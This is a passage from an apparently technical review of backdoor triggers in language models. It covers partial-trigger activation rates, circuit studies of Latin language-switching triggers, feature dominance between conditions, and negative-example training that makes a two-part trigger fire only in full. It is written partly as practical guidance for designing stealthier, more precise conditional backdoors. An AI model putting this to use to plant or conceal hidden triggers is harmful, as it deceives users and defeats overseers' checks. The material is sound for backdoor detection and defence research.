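| Random | 63.8% / 16.3% | 16.8% / 9.2% | 13.1% / 5.1% | 16.2% / 5.8% |

A model fine-tuned without poisoning makes the same mistake on 9.9 per cent of negative SST2 reviews that end with the whole phrase. Against that baseline, adding "seriously" at the end changed about one in eight of the answers that would otherwise have been right, and adding the full phrase changed 99 per cent. When the researchers trained a model with "Seriously" as the entire trigger, the word worked on 94 per cent of test reviews, so its weakness as a fragment comes from the model having learned it as part of a phrase.

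Other fragments worked much better. The next table covers a second trigger, "Give your honest opinion.", placed at the end of the review.

| Fine-tuned on | Words present | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 and IMDB | Full phrase | 100% | 79.2% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| | "honest" | 51.5% | 15.9% | 26.8% | 23.8% |
| | "opinion" | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Yelp and IMDB | Full phrase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
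| | "Give your honest" | 90.7% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| | "honest opinion" | 87.9% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| | "Give your opinion" | 64.5% | 24.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

The partial triggers "seriously" and "opinion" worked much less well than the full trigger, as the study's summary says of partial triggers generally, but "Give your honest" still worked on nine out of ten SST2 reviews. Near-synonyms worked even better. With "truthful" in place of "honest", the phrase succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time on all four sets of reviews.

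The position of the phrase was also open to interpretation. If the phrase always comes at the end of a training review, "the phrase is present" and "the phrase is at the end" fit equally well. The researchers moved it at test time, with these results on SST2:

| Position in training | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random | Tested at fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
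| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| Fixed | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

The model trained with the phrase at the end learned something between the two rules. Random placement removed most of the dependence on position but weakened the trigger. Oddly, in the bottom row, the phrase worked better at either end of the review than in the position used for training. The researchers suggest this is because a phrase inserted mid-sentence makes little sense. When they moved randomly placed triggers to the next sentence boundary, in both training and testing, success on SST2 rose from 64 to 97 per cent. The same change raised success on IMDB only from 17 to 23 per cent. This may be because SST2 reviews are so short that the next boundary is probably often the end of the text.

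Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, report a result closer to the equal-strength example. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on text-classification tasks and put "James Bond" into 150 examples with changed labels, about 3 per cent of the total. The full name then produced the target label 86.8 per cent of the time, "James" alone 42.7 per cent and "Bond" alone 40.8 per cent. A name that had never been a trigger produced it about 20 per cent of the time, the model's ordinary error rate.

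Each half of the name therefore had a similar, middling effect, which roughly fits the linear picture. In a logistic classifier, each condition adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the target output. "James" adds about 1.1 and "Bond" about 1.0, which together would raise the rate from 20 per cent to roughly 67. The observed rate was 87 per cent, so the pair had some effect beyond the sum of its parts. Word order also mattered, since "Bond James" worked much less often. The model had partly learned to require the whole name.

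Adding more triggered examples didn't stop partial triggers from working. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on "James Bond" along with other two-word triggers that the model represented similarly, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the success rate for "James" alone rose from 43 to 71 per cent. It stayed at 43 per cent when the other triggers were less similar. All the added examples contained full triggers, so they didn't show how the model should respond to only part of one, and they fitted a looser rule such as "a first name like James" as well as they fitted the rule that both words must appear.

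### Microsoft's measurements

*The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that fragments activate the target behaviour much more strongly. Its main trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models process as five tokens (words or pieces of words). The target behaviour is to repeat one fixed sentence. The researchers drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each size from zero to five, and put them into prompts the models had not seen in training.

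In Gemma models with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and one of the vertical bars was enough by itself. Llama models with 8 billion weights responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. In its public summary, Microsoft says more broadly that approximate and corrupted versions of a trigger can also work at high rates.

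Microsoft's scanner found some further examples. DEPLOY with the opening bar worked every time in two Gemma models, as did MENT with the closing bar in one Llama model. In two other Llama models, a bar followed by part of an unrelated question also worked every time. These cases show that such fragments exist, but not how likely a given fragment is to work, because the scanner looks for strings that change a model's output.

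The researchers also report a "false trigger rate" of at most 7 per cent for every Gemma model, but they measured it on prompts with no part of the trigger, so the rate doesn't cover prompts that contain only part of it.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the three sets of results side by side. Each baseline is the rate of the target output without an effective trigger.

| Source | Full trigger | Triggered share of training data | Baseline | One part alone |
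|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* | "tell me seriously" | 2.6% | 10% (SST2) | 21% ("seriously", SST2) |
| Sivapiromrat and colleagues | "James Bond" | 3% | 20% | 41 to 43% |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | DEPLOYMENT between bars | 50% | 0 to 7% (Gemma) | About 50% (one token, Gemma) |

Some of the variation can be traced to the fragment, the model or the surrounding text, because the experiments changed one of these while holding the others constant. The fragments "honest" and "opinion" had very different effects on the same model with the same reviews. Gemma and Phi-4-mini learned the same trigger from the same data but responded differently to parts of it. "Give your honest" was far more effective on SST2 than on IMDB, even though the model's training data included IMDB and not SST2. SST2 reviews are much shorter, so a few added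 words make up more of the text, but nobody has tested whether length explains the difference.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. The amount of poisoning may play a part, since half of Microsoft's training examples contained the trigger, and in the linear classifier a larger share pushes partial triggers towards activation. But it can't fully explain the result, because Phi-4-mini had the same share and was less susceptible.

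The type of trigger may also contribute. Vertical bars are rare in ordinary questions, so the clean examples would seldom have shown a bar with a normal answer, whereas "seriously" is a common word that can appear in both positive and negative reviews. The task could matter as well. A negative review contains evidence for the correct label, and a weak fragment of the trigger may not outweigh it. Repeating a fixed sentence doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt in the same way.

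A fairly small experiment would separate these possibilities. A researcher could train one model on "tell me seriously" at several doses, once with a sentiment label as the target and once with a fixed sentence, and test every subset of the three words each time. Until someone does this, researchers can't safely assume whether fragments of the phrase will work as triggers in a new model.

### How Gaperon combines the words of its trigger

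Another approach is to study how a network joins the parts of a trigger by finding the circuit, meaning the components that together produce the triggered behaviour. The best-studied case is the Gaperon suite, which has two three-word Latin triggers, one to switch to French and one to switch to German. Its developers planted them during pre-training, the long first round of training.

The main method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model once with the real trigger and once with a corrupted or fake one, then copies a single internal value from the first run into the second. If this makes French output more likely in the second run, that value carried information about the trigger.

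In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language triggers in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, using fake Latin phrases of the same length for comparison. Information about the trigger usually gathered at its last token within the first quarter of the layers. They also examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Of the ten heads most important for a trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for ordinary text in the same language. The trigger seems to use machinery the model already had for choosing its output language.

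*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines the French trigger in the 8-billion-weight model more closely. In the original order, the three words cause a switch 98.9 per cent of the time. Four of the other five orders still work at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, works 69.8 per cent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries has a much larger effect, with only 12 per cent of shuffled prompts favouring French, compared with 98 per cent of properly triggered ones.

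The study's explanation has two stages. In the first, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words' contributions together at the last position. The words can appear in any order because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. No head is responsible for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. In the second stage, the signal passes through the middle layers in a form that language detectors trained on ordinary French don't pick up, and the last layer turns most of it into a preference for French words.

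The linear classifier also adds contributions, and a sum alone doesn't require every term. The study scores the model's preference for French over English, with a median of about 5.5 for prompts with the trigger and −0.7 for prompts without it. If each word supplied a third of the difference and nothing later imposed a threshold, two words would give about 3.4 and one word about 1.4, so both scores would still favor French. If a later layer acts like the nonlinear unit described above, one or two words might have no effect.

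The published experiments can't distinguish between these, because none of them leaves a word out of the trigger. The paper says that word order doesn't matter as long as all three words are present, but the experiment it cites blocks the model's access to the whole trigger, not to a single word.

*LLM Forensics* suggests that finding features that detect a trigger is not enough to identify the circuit behind the response. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, gave more control. Switching off a selected set at layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight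 model cut the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points, and adding one such feature made up to 95 per cent of untriggered prompts continue in French.

The comparison prompts in that study were translation requests and general text from which the researchers had removed any trigger. A feature that responded only to the trigger's last word could therefore have scored almost perfectly as a detector of the whole phrase. This test of the network's internal features has the same gap as the behavioural tests.

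No published circuit study seems to cover a trigger with two separate conditions, such as a company name in the system message and a topic in the question. Gaperon's triggers are phrases of adjacent words learned in pre-training, so a fine-tuned model may combine its conditions quite differently. The existing methods would suit the problem if researchers ran them on all four cases (both conditions, each one alone, and neither). They would need to find a component that is active when both conditions hold but not when only one does, then show that switching it off removes the behaviour.

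## When one condition outweighs the other

The linear classifier in the previous section received two equally strong signals, so each partial trigger fell halfway between normal and triggered. Real conditions, such as the name "Marlow" and the topic of gardening, are seldom equally strong. The more conspicuous condition can then control the behaviour while the model largely ignores the other, an effect Wen and colleagues call feature dominance.

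### An example with unequal strengths

Suppose condition A gives a signal five times as strong as B's. The full trigger is then the point (5,1) instead of (1,1), and the empty input is still (0,0). Training on these two points with the same maximum-margin rule gives $b = -1$ and requires

$$5w_1 + w_2 \ge 2$$

The smallest weights that satisfy this are proportional to the signals, $w_1 = 10/26 \approx 0.385$ and $w_2 = 2/26 \approx 0.077$. With these weights, the four cases score as follows.

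| Case | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0,0) | −1 |
| A only | (5,0) | +0.92 |
| B only | (0,1) | −0.92 |
| Both | (5,1) | +1 |

A alone scores almost as high as the full trigger, and B alone scores almost as low as the empty input, so A is nearly enough to trigger the behavior on its own and B makes little difference.

The effect is this large because A has both the larger signal and the larger weight, so it contributes 25 times as much to the score as B. If A is $s$ times as strong as B, A alone scores $(s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$, which is already +0.6 when $s$ is 2. Gradient descent from zero weights produces the same ratio between the weights, because each update changes a weight in proportion to its signal.

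Adding the two partial triggers to the training data, both with normal answers, changes the maximum-margin solution to $w_1 = 0.4$, $w_2 = 2$ and $b = -3$, which scores the full trigger at +1 and each partial trigger at −1. A's weight has hardly changed, but B's is 26 times as large as before. Gradient descent eventually reaches this solution, but slowly, because B's signal is weak. A short training run could therefore end with the model still following the rule "A", even though the data contradict it.

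### A word plus an input length

Wen and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a model to show its target behaviour only if the input both began with "cf" and reached a certain length. Their training set had four groups.

| Group | Examples | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 3,000 | Normal |
| "cf", below the threshold | 300 | Normal |
| No "cf", at or above the threshold | 300 | Normal |
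| "cf", at or above the threshold | 300 | Target behaviour |

Only one of the 16 possible rules fits these examples. Yet the trained model began to respond to "cf" in inputs that were still too short. Dominance appeared even though the training data already included both kinds of partial trigger.

The numbers of examples don't explain why "cf" outweighed length. If the clean examples are all short, the rules "cf alone" and "length alone" each get 3,600 of the 3,900 examples right, or 92.3 per cent. Wen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to salience, since "cf" is a token that is either present or absent, while length is continuous and much less conspicuous.

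The dominance was only partial, though, and the evidence for it is mostly activation curves. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on length alone, without "cf", also activate somewhat too early, so some of the premature response to "cf" could come from imprecise length detection rather than from giving length too little weight. Comparing a length-only model with a "cf" model that has the same threshold would show how much "cf" adds.

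The remedy was boundary-aware sampling, which trains the model more often on partial triggers whose length is close to the threshold. Afterward, inputs with "cf" that were below the threshold produced the target output about as rarely as in a clean model, and those above it still produced it reliably.

It makes sense that examples near the threshold help most. If the threshold is 64 tokens and the 300 short "cf" inputs are spread evenly between 20 and 63, only about 20 of them are within three tokens of the threshold. A slightly wrong rule, such as "cf, and at least 60 tokens", gets all but about 27 of the 300 right, so most of the examples do little to correct it. Adding more short inputs at random would mostly add ones that this rule already gets right.

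### Why the length boundary is blurred

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to open its answer with a fixed phrase whenever the input reached 64 tokens. The phrase's frequency should have jumped from 0 to 100 per cent at that length, but it rose gradually.

| Input length in tokens | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

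At 63 tokens, more than half of the answers are false activations, and at 65 a quarter of activations are missing.

The likely cause is the way language models represent position. Attention heads have no built-in sense of order, so developers have to supply each token's position separately. Many open models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers inside a token's vector by an angle proportional to its position. When attention compares a vector $q$ at position $m$ with a vector $k$ at position $n$, the result is

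$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^{\top}(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^{\top} R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

where $R_{\varphi}$ is a rotation by the angle $\varphi$, and $\theta$ is the angle per token. Only the distance $n-m$ matters, and one extra token changes the angle by just one step. For a pair that rotates by 0.01 radians per token, the cosine of the angle is 0.808 at a distance of 63 and 0.802 at a distance of 64. Nothing marks 64 as special. Other pairs rotate much faster, but they come full circle every few tokens, so on their own they can't distinguish 64 from many shorter distances.

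Wen and colleagues tested whether the model uses relative distance. They had trained a Gemma model with 4 billion weights to label any news text of at least 90 tokens as "World". For the test, they gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers.

| Position numbers | Texts labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.2% |
| All raised by 40 or by 80 | 24.2% |
| Multiplied by 2 | 81.7% |
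| Multiplied by 3 | 100% |

The 24.2 per cent is the share of texts for which "World" is the right label. Raising all positions equally, which keeps the distances between tokens the same, had no effect. Increasing those distances triggered the backdoor in texts that were far too short. Adding 50 padding tokens that attention ignores had no effect, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the physical length of the sequence.

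The result for doubling also fits a blurred boundary. The positions in a 90-token text span a distance of 89, and doubling stretches any text of 46 tokens or more to at least that distance. If the lengths were evenly spread, about half of the texts would reach it. But doubling changed roughly three quarters of the labels that weren't already "World", so some texts probably activated the backdoor even though their stretched span was below the threshold.

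Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal state contains information about text length. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell texts of at least 90 tokens from texts of at most 65, using only the internal state at the last token. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random long text above a random short one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score dropped to 0.90 by layer 34 in a clean model but stayed at 1 in every layer of the backdoored model.

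Fine-tuning evidently preserved a signal that the clean model partly discards. The probe doesn't show how finely the model measures length, because the test left out inputs between 65 and 90 tokens long. Both the position test and the probe used a model trained on length alone. They make it plausible that the "cf" model could detect length too, but nobody has confirmed this by running the same tests on that model.

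### The cost of a sharper boundary

In the length-only setting, boundary-aware sampling reduced activation at lengths just below the threshold, but it also lowered the peak success rate, at lengths where the backdoor had worked reliably before.

This is hard to avoid when the response is smooth. In the 64-token example above, if training only lowered the log-odds equally at every length, the whole curve would slide to the right. Cutting the activation rate at 63 tokens from 55 to 5 per cent would then also cut it from 75 to 11 per cent at 65 tokens and from 95 to 45 per cent at 66. Training must also make the curve steeper to reduce false activations without causing missed ones. The curve did become steeper in the "cf" experiment, where Wen and colleagues report a much sharper boundary and reliable activation above it.

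This method also requires an accurate token count. If the count is slightly off, some supposed near misses will meet the length condition and teach the model to answer normally when it should activate. Wen and colleagues deliberately added such contradictory examples to their length-only training sets. When they raised the number of these examples from 20 to 100, the ASR of a threshold trigger fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. The ASR of a trigger that required one exact length fell further, from 97 to 78 per cent.

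### A word plus an image

Dominance also appears when one condition is a word and the other is part of an image. Huang and colleagues trained models that answer questions about images, using a trigger that combined the word "perhaps" in the question with a small red square in the middle of the image. The training data included as many examples of each partial trigger as of the full trigger. The square alone almost never activated the behaviour, but in some cases the word alone activated it more than 60 per cent of the time.

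With LLaMA-7B on a visual question-answering dataset, raising the poisoning ratio from 1 to 5 per cent reduced false activation by the word alone from 22 to 6 per cent and raised the ASR from 89 to 96 per cent. Huang and colleagues speculate that the word dominates because, unlike a red square, it carries meaning for the model.

Walmer and colleagues, working two years earlier with smaller models, had a more specific explanation. A separate object detector, which training left unchanged, first turned each picture into a list of recognised objects, and their models received only that list. The detector often failed to detect a plain coloured patch, so they also designed patches that it would reliably recognise as something, such as purple flowers. The table gives average results over eight training runs for the best patch of each kind, with "consider" as the trigger word.

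| Patch | Partial triggers in training | Both | Word only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain | Yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Recognisable | No | 100% | 98.2% | 0.02% |
| Recognisable | Yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

In the rows without partial triggers, the models relied almost entirely on the word, even when the detector could recognise the patch, because the word alone was enough to get every training example right.

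The plain patch has an additional problem, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose the detector registers it in a share $v$ of images, and the backdoor always works in those. In the remaining images, the model sees only the word, so it should activate at the word-only rate $q$:

$$\text{ASR} = v + (1-v)\,q$$

With an ASR of 78.5 per cent and a $q$ of 22.7 per cent, $v$ comes to about 72 per cent. The training set had equal numbers of full triggers and word-only examples, so for every 100 word-only examples with a normal answer, there would be 28 full triggers that looked the same to the model but had the target answer. The target answer would be right in 22 per cent of these 128 cases, close to the observed 22.7. The match may be partly luck, because a model that picks its most probable answer doesn't have to reproduce such proportions. Still, it suggests that the remaining false activations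 came mainly from missing information, which more partial triggers of the same kind could not supply but a recognisable patch did.

### Two ordinary words

One condition may dominate even when both are plain words. In the emotion-labelling task that Huang and colleagues used, the trigger was "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. When the training data included no partial triggers, "frankly" alone activated a LLaMA-7B model's backdoor 86 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the poisoning ratio, while "instantly" alone activated it at most 2 per cent of the time.

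The next table shows the results at a poisoning ratio of 1 per cent when the training data did include partial triggers. The full-trigger figures are the published ASR, corrected as before for messages that the unpoisoned model already labels "joy".

| Model | Full trigger | "instantly" only | "frankly" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 14% | 0.1% | 17% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| LLaMA-30B | 41% | 0.6% | 39% |

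In the smallest and largest models, the full trigger worked about as well as "frankly" alone, so "instantly" added almost nothing. In the middle-sized model, "instantly" was the stronger word. The dominant word in a pair can therefore differ between models, and it may also differ between training runs of the same model.

For LLaMA-7B, a simpler experiment would have predicted the outcome. Huang and colleagues also trained models with each word alone as the trigger. At the same 1 per cent, "frankly" reached an ASR of 92 per cent, while "instantly" reached 17 per cent, no better than a model with no poisoning. The image models fit the same pattern. In the larger collection that Walmer and colleagues released, question words used as single triggers worked every time, recognisable patches 89 per cent of the time and plain patches 59 per cent. A researcher planning a two-part trigger could first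 train on each condition separately with only a few examples. If one is much easier to learn, it will probably outweigh the other.

### Simplicity bias and shortcut learning

Before anyone applied this problem to two-part triggers, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a broader version of it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes. In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks.

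The networks used only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change the predictions, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could classify them with 95 per cent accuracy. In a synthetic dataset, networks relied on one simple feature rather than 249 complex ones, even when the simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time and the complex ones were always right.

This closely matches training a two-part trigger without partial examples, where A and B each predict the answer perfectly. The "cf" experiment differs because neither condition was sufficient by itself, so applying the finding to it is an inference.

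*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's experiments, networks sometimes relied on a more available feature over a more predictive one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. An image classifier that could use the colour of either a large circle or a small square relied on the circle even when the square predicted the label better. In the "cf" training set, the word and the length were equally predictive, so a difference in availability is a natural explanation for why one outweighed the other.

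Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models are relatively unbiased, which seems to conflict with the example that opened this section. Their two features sometimes disagreed, so training could reveal how well each one predicted the label. In our example, the only inputs are (0,0) and (5,1), so the features never disagree and the model relies more on the one with the stronger signal. The linear example therefore explains why one condition dominates when the training data contains no partial triggers. When the data does contain them, the example suggests only that learning will be slow, whereas the networks that Hermann and colleagues studied had a bias that comes from nonlinearity itself.

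Both groups worked with synthetic data and images, and it is not obvious how to apply their definitions to text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. Nobody can yet calculate whether "the system message names Marlow" is simpler for a language model than "the question is about gardening".

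When one condition dominates, the other can still have some effect. According to *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), complex features keep some influence when the simple ones predict the label only for certain subgroups, much as a decision tree applies a second test after the first. A partly trained "cf" model may work this way, checking for the word first and then, less reliably, for the length.

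Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a reason why more data can help. They treat learning as a trade-off between the cost of describing a rule and the cost of describing the data given that rule. Applied to a two-part trigger, suppose the rule "A and B" costs $K$ bits more to describe than "A", and each of $n$ training examples with A alone costs $c$ bits to record as an exception to "A". The fuller rule is worth its price when

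$$n\,c > K$$

Both image studies fit this prediction. Huang and colleagues found that false activation by "perhaps" fell as they added poisoned examples. In Walmer and colleagues' experiments with a plain patch, false activation by "consider" fell from 45 to 23 per cent when they raised the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In these terms, boundary-aware sampling raises $n$ for the examples that an imprecise length rule misclassifies. However, Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a partly artificial benchmark, and no one has measured $K$ for a real pair of conditions in a language model.

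## Training on examples that contain only one condition

A negative example contains part of the trigger, or something close to it, and has a normal answer. For the whale-fact model, a researcher could pair a question about rice with a Marlow system message (A only) and a question about roses with another company's system message (B only), leaving the whale fact out of both answers. The A-only example contradicts the rules "A" and "A or B", and the B-only example contradicts "B" and "A or B". With both kinds in the training data, "A and B" is the only one of these rules that fits. The "cf" experiment showed that a model can still follow a looser rule for a while, so the number and kind of negative examples also matter.

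### Incomplete sets of words

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, began with an older kind of backdoor that used a whole sentence as its trigger. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, as a classifier on IMDB film reviews. Some of the reviews had a changed label and an extra sentence, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They then put shorter sentences made from the same words into test reviews and counted how often the model gave the target label, which was the origin of the false triggered rate.

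They also trained a second model on data that included negative examples, using the three words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" as its trigger.

| Sentence added to the review | Sentence trigger, no negatives | Three-word trigger, with negatives |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 10.6% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.3% |
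| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 7.4% |
| "My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| "My friends have watched this movie last weekend" | 80.3% | 9.3% |

A model without a backdoor wrongly gives the target label to about 6 or 7 per cent of these reviews, so the second model has only a few percentage points of false activation left.

Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned a clean model. They then inserted all three trigger words at random positions in a tenth of the reviews that did not have the target label, and changed those labels to the target. For each pair of trigger words, they made negative examples by inserting the pair into a tenth of the reviews of every label and leaving the labels unchanged. If the two labels are equally common, this gives six negative examples for each triggered one.

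The examples that contain only part of the trigger have to include both positive and negative reviews. If "friends" and "cinema" appeared together only in negative reviews, the model would learn to label any review containing both words as negative, which would be a second backdoor. The whale-fact model could acquire one too if the researcher wrote all the A-only answers by hand in a brisk style and took the other answers from a public dataset. Marlow customers would then get brisk answers. The researcher can avoid this by generating every normal answer with the original model.

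Yang and colleagues used negative examples that were missing one trigger word, but none that contained only one. Even so, the first three short sentences in the table, which contain one trigger word each, activate the model no more often than the two sentences that contain a pair. This is expected if adding a trigger word never makes activation less likely, because a model that behaves normally with two of the words should then also do so with one. In that case, a trigger of $n$ words would need only $n$ kinds of negative example, one for each missing word. The researchers got similar results with four-word triggers.

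Across five datasets of reviews and online comments, the average false triggered rate was 55 to 99 per cent for the sentence triggers and 4 to 10 per cent for the three-word triggers. The full trigger's success rate differed by less than 1.5 points between the two types. In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) reran the method on one of the datasets and got a success rate of 99.2 per cent, close to the original 98.5, but did not measure false activation.

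It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the negatives, because the two models differ in other ways. The second was trained on scattered words instead of a fixed sentence, and its backdoor training changed only the embeddings of those three words (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model). An input with none of these words therefore gets the same output as before, which rules out new false activations in the "neither" case. Changing only embeddings wouldn't work for a condition such as "the user asks about gardening", which has no fixed list of words.

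The three-word trigger also survived further fine-tuning less well than the sentence trigger in one test. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors using one dataset and then fine-tuned the models on clean data from another. In two of three such tests, the three-word trigger still worked at least 94 per cent of the time. In the third, which used Yelp reviews first and then IMDB, it worked only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the sentence trigger. The researchers suggest that models memorise a fixed sentence more easily than several independent words. Anyone who fine-tunes a model again after installing a two-part trigger should repeat the tests for missed activation.

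### The composite-trigger method

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to larger language models in 2023, and their experiments give a cleaner view of what negatives do, because they trained the same model with and without them. They minimise a loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, with three terms:

$$\min_{w}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,\,s)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\mathcal{L}\big(M_w(p), s\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(p_+,\,s_+)\in D_+}\mathcal{L}\big(M_w(p_+), s_+\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(p_-,\,s)\in D_-}\mathcal{L}\big(M_w(p_-), s\big)$$

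Here $M_w$ is the model with weights $w$. The clean term pairs an ordinary prompt $p$ with its normal answer $s$. The positive term pairs a fully triggered prompt $p_+$ with the target answer $s_+$. The negative term pairs a prompt $p_-$, which contains only some of the trigger words, with $s$, the normal answer to the same prompt without those words. As written, each term is an average, so the three sets count equally whatever their size, whereas in ordinary training on one pooled dataset each set counts in proportion to its size.

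Suppose a trigger has $n$ words, each with its own part of the prompt. Each word is either present or absent, which gives $2^n$ combinations. One of these is the full trigger and another is the empty prompt, so the number of incomplete combinations is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{k} = 2^n - 2$$

A trigger made of two words has 2 incomplete combinations, one made of three has 6, and one made of five has 30. By the argument above, a designer using $n$ words might need to cover only the $n$ combinations that lack exactly one word. For a two-part trigger, both counts are 2.

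### Both words in the wrong place

Huang and colleagues first trained the model on these two kinds of negative example, but it still misfired when both trigger words were in the same part of the prompt. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B on the emotion-labelling task, where "instantly" belongs in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. The poisoning ratio is 10 per cent throughout.

| Words in the test prompt | No negatives | Two kinds | Five kinds |
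|---|---|---|---|
| Both in their proper places | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| "frankly" in the message | 100% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4% |
| Both in the message | 100% | 22.6% | 1.7% |
| Swapped | 94.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| "instantly" in the message | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

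An unpoisoned model scores between 2 and 3 per cent on the seven incomplete or misplaced triggers.

A model trained without negative examples shows the triggered behaviour more than 93 per cent of the time when "frankly" appears anywhere, even in the instruction, and almost never when the word is absent.

The two kinds of negative trained the model to require both words, but not to require each in its exact place. The model seems to have tolerated one misplaced word but not two. When both words were in the same part of the prompt, so that one was misplaced, the false activation rate was 23 or 44 per cent. When the words were swapped, so that both were misplaced, the rate was only 3 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to the position of the words. The result for swapped words suggests that this is too strong, because a model that ignored position would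 respond to the swapped pair as readily as to the correct one.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues added three more kinds of negative example, with both words in the instruction, both in the message, or the two words swapped. The swapped examples may have been unnecessary at this poisoning ratio, but at 3 per cent the model trained on two kinds of negative example still misfired on 9 per cent of swapped prompts.

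They left two cases out of training, namely "frankly" alone in the instruction and "instantly" alone in the message. Each of the two words can be absent, in the instruction, or in the message, which gives 3² = 9 arrangements. Excluding the clean prompt and the correct trigger leaves the seven false triggers in the table, five of which appear in training. The other two test whether the model applies the rule to arrangements it hasn't seen, and it does. The test is fairly easy, though, because both cases already had low misfire rates when training included only two kinds of negative.

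There are five kinds of negative, and by default each has as many examples as the full trigger. The emotion dataset has 16,000 training messages. At a poisoning ratio of 10 per cent, Huang and colleagues add 1,600 triggered examples and 8,000 negatives, so negatives make up 31 per cent of the final training set and triggered examples 6 per cent. The poisoning ratio understates how much data the method adds because it leaves out the negatives.

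### How much data the rule takes

When trained with all five kinds of negative example, GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, made fewer errors of both kinds as the poisoning ratio rose. At a ratio of 1 per cent, the full trigger worked 81.50 per cent of the time and "instantly" alone set off the behaviour 32.94 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, the figures were 96.17 and 3.44 per cent.

Huang and colleagues then kept the triggered examples at 3 per cent and halved the number of negatives. False activation by "instantly" rose about tenfold, to 35.11 per cent. This setting had 240 negatives of each kind, compared with 160 in the 1 per cent setting and 480 in the full 3 per cent setting. The settings with 160 and 240 negatives had nearly the same false activation rate, even though the 1 per cent setting had twice as many negatives per triggered example. The absolute number of negatives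 may therefore matter more than the ratio, although three results are weak evidence.

The ablation on LLaMA-7B shows that too few examples can have a different effect. As before, the full-trigger figures below are corrected for messages that the unpoisoned model already labels "joy".

| Poisoning ratio | Kinds of negative | Full trigger | "frankly" in the message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 100% | 100% |
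| 1% | Two | 28% | 27% |
| 1% | Five | 14% | 17% |
| 3% | None | 100% | 100% |
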